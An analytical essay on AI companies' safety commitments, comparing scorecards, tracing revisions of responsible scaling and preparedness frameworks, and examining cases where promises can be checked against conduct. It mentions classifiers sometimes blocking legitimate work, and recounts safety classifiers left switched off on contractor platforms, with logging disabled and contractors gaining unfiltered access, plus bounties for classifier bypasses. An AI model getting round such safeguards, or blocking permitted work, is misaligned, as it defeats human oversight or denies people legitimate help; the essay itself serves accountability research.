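The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and other researchers' assessments. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and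 Z.ai answered.

Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best. They applied absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another, and each reviewer chose how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

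| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
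| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring conduct. It covers how models perform on safety benchmarks, how companies respond to serious incidents, and military use of their models. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud lower grades than Meta for sharing information but higher grades for current harms, so grades in this area do not simply follow those for disclosure. The institute warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the real harm. Incidents may also come to light more often at companies that attract more lawsuits and press attention.

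Such evidence about results could help reveal means–ends decoupling. Several reviewers noted that strong benchmark scores coexist with serious harms from products in use. But to establish means–ends decoupling, they would also have to show that the company followed its own safety policy, which is outside the index's scope.

### Whether rhetoric outpaces behaviour

One of the index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The reviewers give largely political examples. They contrast the public statements of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's conduct on policy, which they call largely uncooperative. Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while xAI stayed mostly silent on policy. The reviewers also criticise OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for reversing its position on Illinois legislation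 within a month.

These examples are a reason to discount what chief executives say about safety, but most would not count as decoupling under the four-part test. An executive's opinion is not a promise by the company. A company can also lobby against an AI safety law and still follow its own safety framework.

The reviewers' comments on whistleblowing come closer to showing decoupling, because they compare written policy with conduct. The reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records were inconsistent with their policies. Some of the evidence is allegations and complaints, which do not establish that the companies retaliated against anyone.

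Survey answers sometimes revealed practices that public documents had not. OpenAI, the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to internal deployment, indicated that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The other companies may do better or worse, but they gave the reviewers nothing so specific to criticise. A company that answers candidly can therefore look worse on a particular point than one that doesn't answer.

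The overall grades reflect how adequate the reviewers judged each company's safety practices to be, not whether the company kept its promises. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F for safety frameworks, and neither has published one. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, whereas DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and Alibaba Cloud both received a D-, although only Z.ai had made the same promise as Mistral. The reviewers also criticised four leading developers for weakening earlier pledges to pause development, but a company that openly changes a promise may be following the new version.

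### The institute's position and Mistral's objection

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Reviewers who think AI companies are taking enormous risks may grade all of them harshly, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. But the ranking could be biased against companies whose leaders think the risks are exaggerated, because companies score higher on one indicator if their executives publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks.

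A similar complaint applies to two other indicators. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The other is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If every indicator in an area counted equally, these two would together be only a thirtieth of the overall grade, so they could hardly explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

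Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run. Customers can add the safety controls their use requires, and outsiders can examine the models. The objection has some force where the index credits safeguards that a developer applies to its own service. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open-weight models and received low grades, which would fit Mistral's complaint. But the objection does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised.

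The institute admits it has to assume companies' official statements are truthful. It also could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues had run into the same problem with this promise, and the institute's larger panel and more varied evidence did not solve it.

### Grading the text of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so they did not need to see internal practice. They scored the 12 published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that does not mention a criterion gets 0% for it, and one that meets the highest standard gets 100%. Firm commitments score higher than statements that a company "may consider" doing something.

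Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the other industries have had decades to develop their practices.

Comparing the frameworks answers part of that excuse. The researchers combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion into what they call the "peer ceiling". A company that copied all the best existing practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the peer ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 frameworks got no credit for internal audit. A company can't easily argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made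 it, though adopting all the best commitments at once could still be harder than adopting any one of them.

The researchers disclose that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third, with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its framework may have scored well partly because its advisers and graders had similar ideas about what a framework should contain.

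A high score does not show that a company follows its framework. Anthropic could ignore much of its framework and still rank first, and Cohere would score 8% even if it followed its own completely. A detailed framework also gives a company more opportunities to break its commitments, because outsiders can check firm commitments but can do little with vague ones. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies with good practices but sparse documents, and overrate companies that write detailed commitments but do not follow them.

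Scores for written policies can also go out of date quickly. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and the company released a substantially new one in February 2026.

### Why the Transparency Index fell

Companies seem to have become less willing to disclose the information that disclosure-based scorecards rely on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its risks and safeguards, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, not far above the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

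The drop in the average score overstates the decline in disclosure, partly because the index covered different companies each year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. The 2024 average also included five companies that the 2025 edition did not score.

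The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it raised the standard for several of them so that companies would have to disclose more useful information. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, but Amazon lost only two, Anthropic five and Google six. The new indicators could easily explain losses that small. They less easily explain the larger losses of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. IBM and Writer improved significantly under the same indicators.

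The share of companies that agreed to the index researchers' request for a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, partly because those reports often include previously unpublished information. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its 37-point fall.

The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it had used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

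None of this is decoupling in itself, because companies had not promised to disclose most of what the index covers. A company can also be unusually open about how it builds a model and still fail to publish a document it promised. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, but when METR checked whether IBM had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

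Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account, because a company that already looks acceptable gains little legitimacy by disclosing more.

### Disclosure, written policy and conduct

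The four scorecards are not fully independent of one another. Two of the four researchers who scored the White House commitments, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Transparency Index, and the method for scoring the commitments was modelled on the index's first edition. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and supporting evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own reviewers decided the grades. Two scorecards may therefore agree about a company because they rely on the same documents and the same ideas about good practice.

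Someone choosing which company to ask for more information can learn a lot from a disclosure score, and a legislator can use the scores for written policy to find commitments that some companies have already accepted. Anyone who wants to know whether a company kept a promise has to check what each item measured rather than rely on the total.

| What the score measures | Scorecard | Result | What a low score means |
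|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Wang and colleagues | Average of 53% | The company published too little to show that it carried out the White House commitments |
| Disclosure | Wan and colleagues | Average of 40 out of 100 | The company reveals little about its models, whether or not it promised to |
| Written policy | Stelling and colleagues | Median of 18% | The safety framework is vague or leaves out important practices |
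| Written policy | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | B- to F | The framework is weak, or the company has not published one |
| Mainly conduct and its results | Future of Life Institute, current harms | B- to F | Models did badly on safety tests, or reviewers objected to incidents or military use, whether or not a promise covered them |

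## Comparing successive versions of safety commitments

A scorecard covers a policy only as it stood on one date. Finding out whether the company has since tightened or loosened the policy requires comparing dated copies and recording which commitments the company added, strengthened, weakened, removed or made conditional. The next step is to compare the dates of those changes with the company's conduct, because a company breaks a rule if it acts against it and changes it afterwards, but not if it loosens the rule first and then does what the new version allows.

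### What twelve revisions changed

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, covering twelve revisions. Zhu called a change to a commitment material if it altered, for example, what triggers the commitment, how binding it is or what follows from a bad test result. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those count as improvements, weakenings make up just under half of the material changes.

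Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For the eight revisions that came with an account, a reader would miss 64% of the material changes. The company had mentioned the general kind of commitment in about half of those cases and nothing in the rest. Readers would miss 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

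Zhu thinks this difference fits decoupling, because an organisation that cares how it looks will say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. But Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may be keener on the new measures.

The counts are approximate, because language models did much of the classification and no human other than Zhu independently checked it. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the seven developers, though the results changed by only a few points when different Claude models classified a sample. The counts also weight every commitment equally, so dropping a pledge to stop training a dangerous model counts the same as dropping one item from a list of tests, and judging how much a revision matters requires reading the clauses.

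### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. More capable models need higher levels. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the required level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

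Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, replacing version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The table includes version 2.2 so that readers don't attribute to version 3.0 changes that Anthropic had already made since the 2023 text.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on competitors |
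| Less careful competitors | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No general promise to meet the strictest safeguards alone |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Safeguards to be defined later | At a minimum, security against theft by states | Research projects on security and close monitoring of AI development; security against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
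| Public reporting | Test results after release, where possible | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert attacks on ASL-3 models, but no review of the company's compliance | A roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic's exception for competitors widened between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 its example of an emergency was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By 2025 the exception applied if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the risk from its own models and press the US government to regulate.

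Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model's risks are contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to go ahead would be greatest.

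Version 3.0 also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and external review. The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards and other work, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Risk Reports must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and they cover some models that it uses only internally. External review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic see the report almost unredacted and publish their opinion of it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its models at the time did not require external review but that it was already running pilots.

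Under version 3.0, Anthropic is expected to explain more but is bound to do less. By Zhu's count, the revision weakened 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26.

Anthropic has since made smaller changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. Version 3.1 added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover, which is an intention rather than a promise. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, according to its changelog.

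### Whether the change came first

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". If so, Anthropic changed the rule before the rule required a pause.

An earlier revision, version 2.2, narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop in the same month that Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It excluded all sophisticated insiders, while the previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at this level came mainly from other routes, such as users tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. That may be right, but the timing gives outsiders reason to wonder whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because of this argument or because it had to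 meet the standard that month.

Anthropic did announce that change, and it published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Its list of versions also offers redlines for later revisions, but not for 3.0, the largest revision. In the policy itself, Anthropic explained why it would no longer promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, although its announcement referred only to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and not to pausing. But Zhu found 27 material changes in version 3.0 that Anthropic's account did not mention even in general terms, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

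### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

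These conditions make OpenAI's exception narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 3.0, because OpenAI has to point to something a competitor has done. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself. By Zhu's count, the same revision weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new text leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. The changelog lists twelve items and does not mention this change.

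Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar ones. That is looser than OpenAI's clause because it does not require a particular event. DeepMind also made one threshold vaguer, changing it from AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Outsiders could have tried to measure a doubling. DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Its next revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

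Meta's 2026 revision strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57, more than any other revision Zhu examined. This also does not fit a pattern of steadily weakening commitments.

### Bans on military use

Several developers also dropped or relaxed bans on military use. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on counter-drone systems. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025.

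OpenAI's and Meta's bans were rules for customers that the companies could waive, while Google's list was a promise about its own conduct. OpenAI changed its policy eleven months before it announced its 2024 partnership with Anduril, so comparing the partnership with the revised policy would show no breach of the deleted wording.

The usual defence of revisions to pause commitments is that a company may be unable to meet the old standard without falling behind. That defence applies less well to Google's revision, since a company can always decline a military contract. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help protect national security. People can reasonably accept that argument, but Google had previously promised not to act on it.

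### Is it a breach to rewrite a promise?

*Taking control* (2023), a report on extinction risk from AI, objected that safety frameworks lacked oversight, accountability and enforcement. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would rewrite their promises once these began to constrain them, which would make the promises empty. After version 3.0 came out, one critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

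The fullest defence of the change is the post that critic was answering, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0 as an Anthropic employee, and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky mainly argues that a pause by one company would not make the world safer, because competitors close behind would treat it as an opportunity and the company that paused would lose influence over how AI develops.

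A pause might still help if it alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky doubts that it would. A developer can reach a point where its tests no longer show that a model is safe but don't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic had been in this position over biological weapons for more than nine months, even after paying for a large trial. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped work because of such inconclusive evidence would look "deluded and over-alarmist".

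Karnofsky also argues that the old pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required security against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without something like a pause, so staff faced "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls. If they had, the result could have been means–ends decoupling, with Anthropic following its policy and still releasing a model that the policy was meant to stop.

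This argument is serious and comes from someone who saw the pressure first-hand, but it supports changing who decides whether a model is dangerous at least as strongly as removing the consequences. An outside assessor whose income did not depend on Anthropic would have felt much less of that pressure. Version 3.0 moves partly in this direction with outside reviews, but the reviewers can only publish their opinion, and the chief executive and another Anthropic official normally make the decision.

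Whether Anthropic broke its commitment depends partly on what it had promised. Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revisions and that METR had recommended from the start an exception for cases where competitors act recklessly. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also made clear that METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. On this view, readers who took the policy as an unconditional pledge misread it, though Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

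The early documents support the critics. In 2023 Anthropic expected most updates to its policy to be "incremental", and the emergency it described was far more extreme than ordinary competition. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause commitment as perhaps its "most notable aspect". Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, also understood it to mean that if Anthropic could not control its models, it "would stop building them". One LessWrong critic reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another says that people chose careers because of it. Karnofsky replies that few people have given specifics about who promised what.

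By May 2025 the text was less absolute, and a careful reader of the footnote on competitors would have known that the pledge could be relaxed. Anthropic did not use that footnote, which would have meant waiting until a competitor passed a threshold without safeguards, then lowering its own safeguards and saying so. Karnofsky considered and rejected this option, partly because staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans, and partly because a last-minute change would have encouraged other companies to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

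Revising a commitment early and openly has advantages over quietly breaching it, because employees, customers and governments learn what the company will do while they still have time to respond. Karnofsky adds that no leading developer would pause for long on its own, so admitting this does little harm. His prediction covers Anthropic's competitors too, and if it is right, similar pledges that other companies still maintain deserve little trust.

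Version 3.0 is not a breach under the four-part test for decoupling. Anthropic had made a dated promise, but there is no public evidence that it trained or released a model when the old text required it to stop. It withdrew an assurance about the future, on which other people may have relied. This mainly makes Anthropic's next promise less credible, because readers now know that the company will drop a central commitment if it comes to think the commitment is unwise.

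### Recoupling that an auditor would not see

The pause revisions are recoupling by lowering the policy, but Anthropic lowered it to fit what it expected to do rather than what it had already done, so the policy changed before any gap between policy and practice had opened.

Compliance checks compare a company's conduct with the text in force, so they would not reveal that a requirement had been removed between versions. Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic trains a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, and its security could not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of its safety policy would have required stronger security, unless Anthropic invoked the exception for competitors. Under version 3.0, an auditor would check whether the company had published its Risk Report, obtained any review it owed and pursued its security research. Anthropic could pass on every count.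 An auditor in 2025 would also have passed the company, because no such model existed then.

Anthropic's yearly outside check would not reveal a weakened commitment, because the check covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a wider problem in which the companies define safety, judge their own compliance and revise their commitments unilaterally. California now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog. Zhu objects that a company can satisfy both without listing each commitment it weakened, and proposes that the law require such a list.

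An auditor could also check a company's conduct against promises it cannot rewrite alone. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in 2024, still include a promise to hold back a model that is too risky. This promise is hard to reconcile with declining to pause unilaterally. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds. A company could therefore keep the promise without ever having to stop, by raising its threshold.

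## Documented cases in which a promise can be checked against conduct

Outsiders can check some promises by AI companies against what the companies did, if the facts become public. These include promises about safeguards already in use and about documents due at a certain time. Anthropic's pledge to pause could not be checked this way, because the company dropped it before any model triggered it.

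### Anthropic's filters on contractor platforms

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the central safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's replies, and block a narrow range of information useful for making biological weapons. At first they covered only biological weapons.

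Anthropic promised in the document that its classifiers for third-party environments would be "consistent across environments". It allowed exemptions because some scientists have good reasons to work without classifiers. Before exempting an organisation, Anthropic would check that the organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules in the past. It would continue to monitor exempt users.

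From that launch until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

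Anthropic disclosed this itself in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The company had used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors and its own staff had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse.

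Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is plausible because the company expects a would-be attacker to need help over weeks or months. But the search relied on one model to find the dangerous transcripts, so staff would not have seen any it missed.

The gap also made an earlier safety assessment wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed who could use its models without the classifiers. One life sciences company had up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances had a separate service, and other exemptions applied to "a few hundred total users". Anthropic also said that since November 2025 large organisations had received exemptions only for individual employees who needed them. The list omitted tens of thousands of contractors who had unfiltered access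 while Anthropic was tightening access for others.

The February report rated the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August the company wrote that it had not considered the contractor platforms, and that the risk in February had in fact been "low". Most of the press coverage was about a separate change. Anthropic also raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. The weapons correction matters more for judging the company's promises, because readers had relied for six months on an assessment that overlooked a gap in the safeguards.

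This case counts as a breach through error. The phrase about consistent classifiers may have referred only to cloud services that host Claude, not to contractors. The breach of the exemption terms is clearer, because Anthropic had promised to monitor exempt users and the flag prevented that. On the known facts, though, managers did not knowingly let the gap continue, so the case fails the fourth part of the test for decoupling. An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second lapse on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

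### Google's late model card

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and its assessments of their risks. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card (another name for a system card).

Fortune (2025) reported the omission on 9 April, about two weeks after the launch. A week later Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). According to Fortune, one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow. According to the card, Google publishes such a report once for each family of models, after general release.

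In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments (Fortune, 2025).

The dispute is about when a report is due. The promises don't specify a number of days, and Google first offered the model as a "preview". A company could reasonably say that it owes a full report only once a product is finished. But members of the public were already using the model, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start. Google's own card also has "Preview" in its title, so the model's preview status evidently did not prevent Google from publishing a card.

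This was a delay of about three weeks, and people still dispute whether it was also a breach. In the April card, Google also promised to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". After Google updated the card on 9 May, that sentence no longer appeared in the introduction. Google may have moved it or decided it was out of date, but it is easy to lose track of a promise in a model card.

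### xAI's missed deadline

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI's safety framework was due by February 2025. The company published an eight-page draft that month and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. xAI missed that deadline. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed, and Çelebi (2025) reported it on 14 May in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

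xAI's eventual answer was the document itself. The framework that xAI (2025) published is dated 20 August 2025, so the final version was at most about three and a half months late.

xAI clearly missed the May deadline, but it is less clear that it broke the Seoul promise. The text that AGORA reproduces asks for "a safety framework focused on severe risks" and does not say whether a draft will do. The Midas Project (2025) took a stricter view in February 2025, when it found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Under that standard, a company that published something inadequate fails along with one that published nothing. The verdict on xAI is therefore a breach of its own deadline, which it later made good, and a disputed breach of the Seoul commitment.

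In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) points out that xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so critics could not hold it to the pledge in them to publish reports. They could still hold it to the Seoul text, which also required companies to disclose what their models can do. Because that text sets no deadline, xAI has the same defence as Google.

### OpenAI's computing power and Meta's chatbot rules

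In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research.

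OpenAI probably broke this promise, but the wording leaves some doubt. The 20% was a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, which is much less than 20% of what it bought later. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory give the work very little at first and catch up later, although dissolving the team made that less likely. To settle the matter, outsiders would need OpenAI's records of how it allocated its computing power and would have to decide which projects count as alignment research.

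Some older complaints about OpenAI and Meta concern the scope of a promise. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed the 2023 commitments a year later. OpenAI paid outsiders who found security flaws, but not those who found problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta's schemes left out important problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even a scheme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". Meta did not test whether its models could copy themselves, a test the commitments mention. It replied that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-copying.

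A later case at Meta is more serious and more unusual, because the conduct was itself a written policy. In September 2024 Meta introduced Instagram accounts for teenagers and assured parents that the accounts had built-in protections. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited content that sexualises children.

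Meta's explanation is hard to accept in full, because Reuters reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. That approval is unusually strong evidence of what the company knew. The promise is less clear, because the assurances about teenagers' accounts dealt with Instagram and did not say what a chatbot might write. The rules also do not show what chatbots actually said to any child. Meta's internal rules plainly contradicted its stated policy, but whether the company broke a particular dated promise is disputed.

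### Safeguards switched on early

The ASL-3 safeguards that did not extend to the contractors are also the best-documented example of a company keeping a burdensome safety promise. Anthropic had committed not to release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. When it launched Claude Opus 4, it had not determined that the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out.

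The February 2026 risk report gives one of the test results behind that decision. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The first score is about 2.5 times the second, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for this test, and a company looking for a reason to avoid the expense could have cited that result. Other tests were more worrying, and some outside experts said the model behaved unlike any they had tested before.

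The classifiers take extra computing power, which Anthropic expected to be "moderate", and they sometimes block legitimate work. Outsiders have seen some of this directly. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new way round the classifiers that works across many dangerous questions, and more than 100 people a month have been trying. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026), who criticises much of the company's reasoning, calls the biology restrictions that came with the later Mythos 5 model "draconian".

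Anthropic kept the promise for ordinary customers before it had to, but did not keep it on the contractor platforms. In the same month, it narrowed the list of insiders its security had to stop. Keeping the promise was also a modest burden compared with holding back a model for months.

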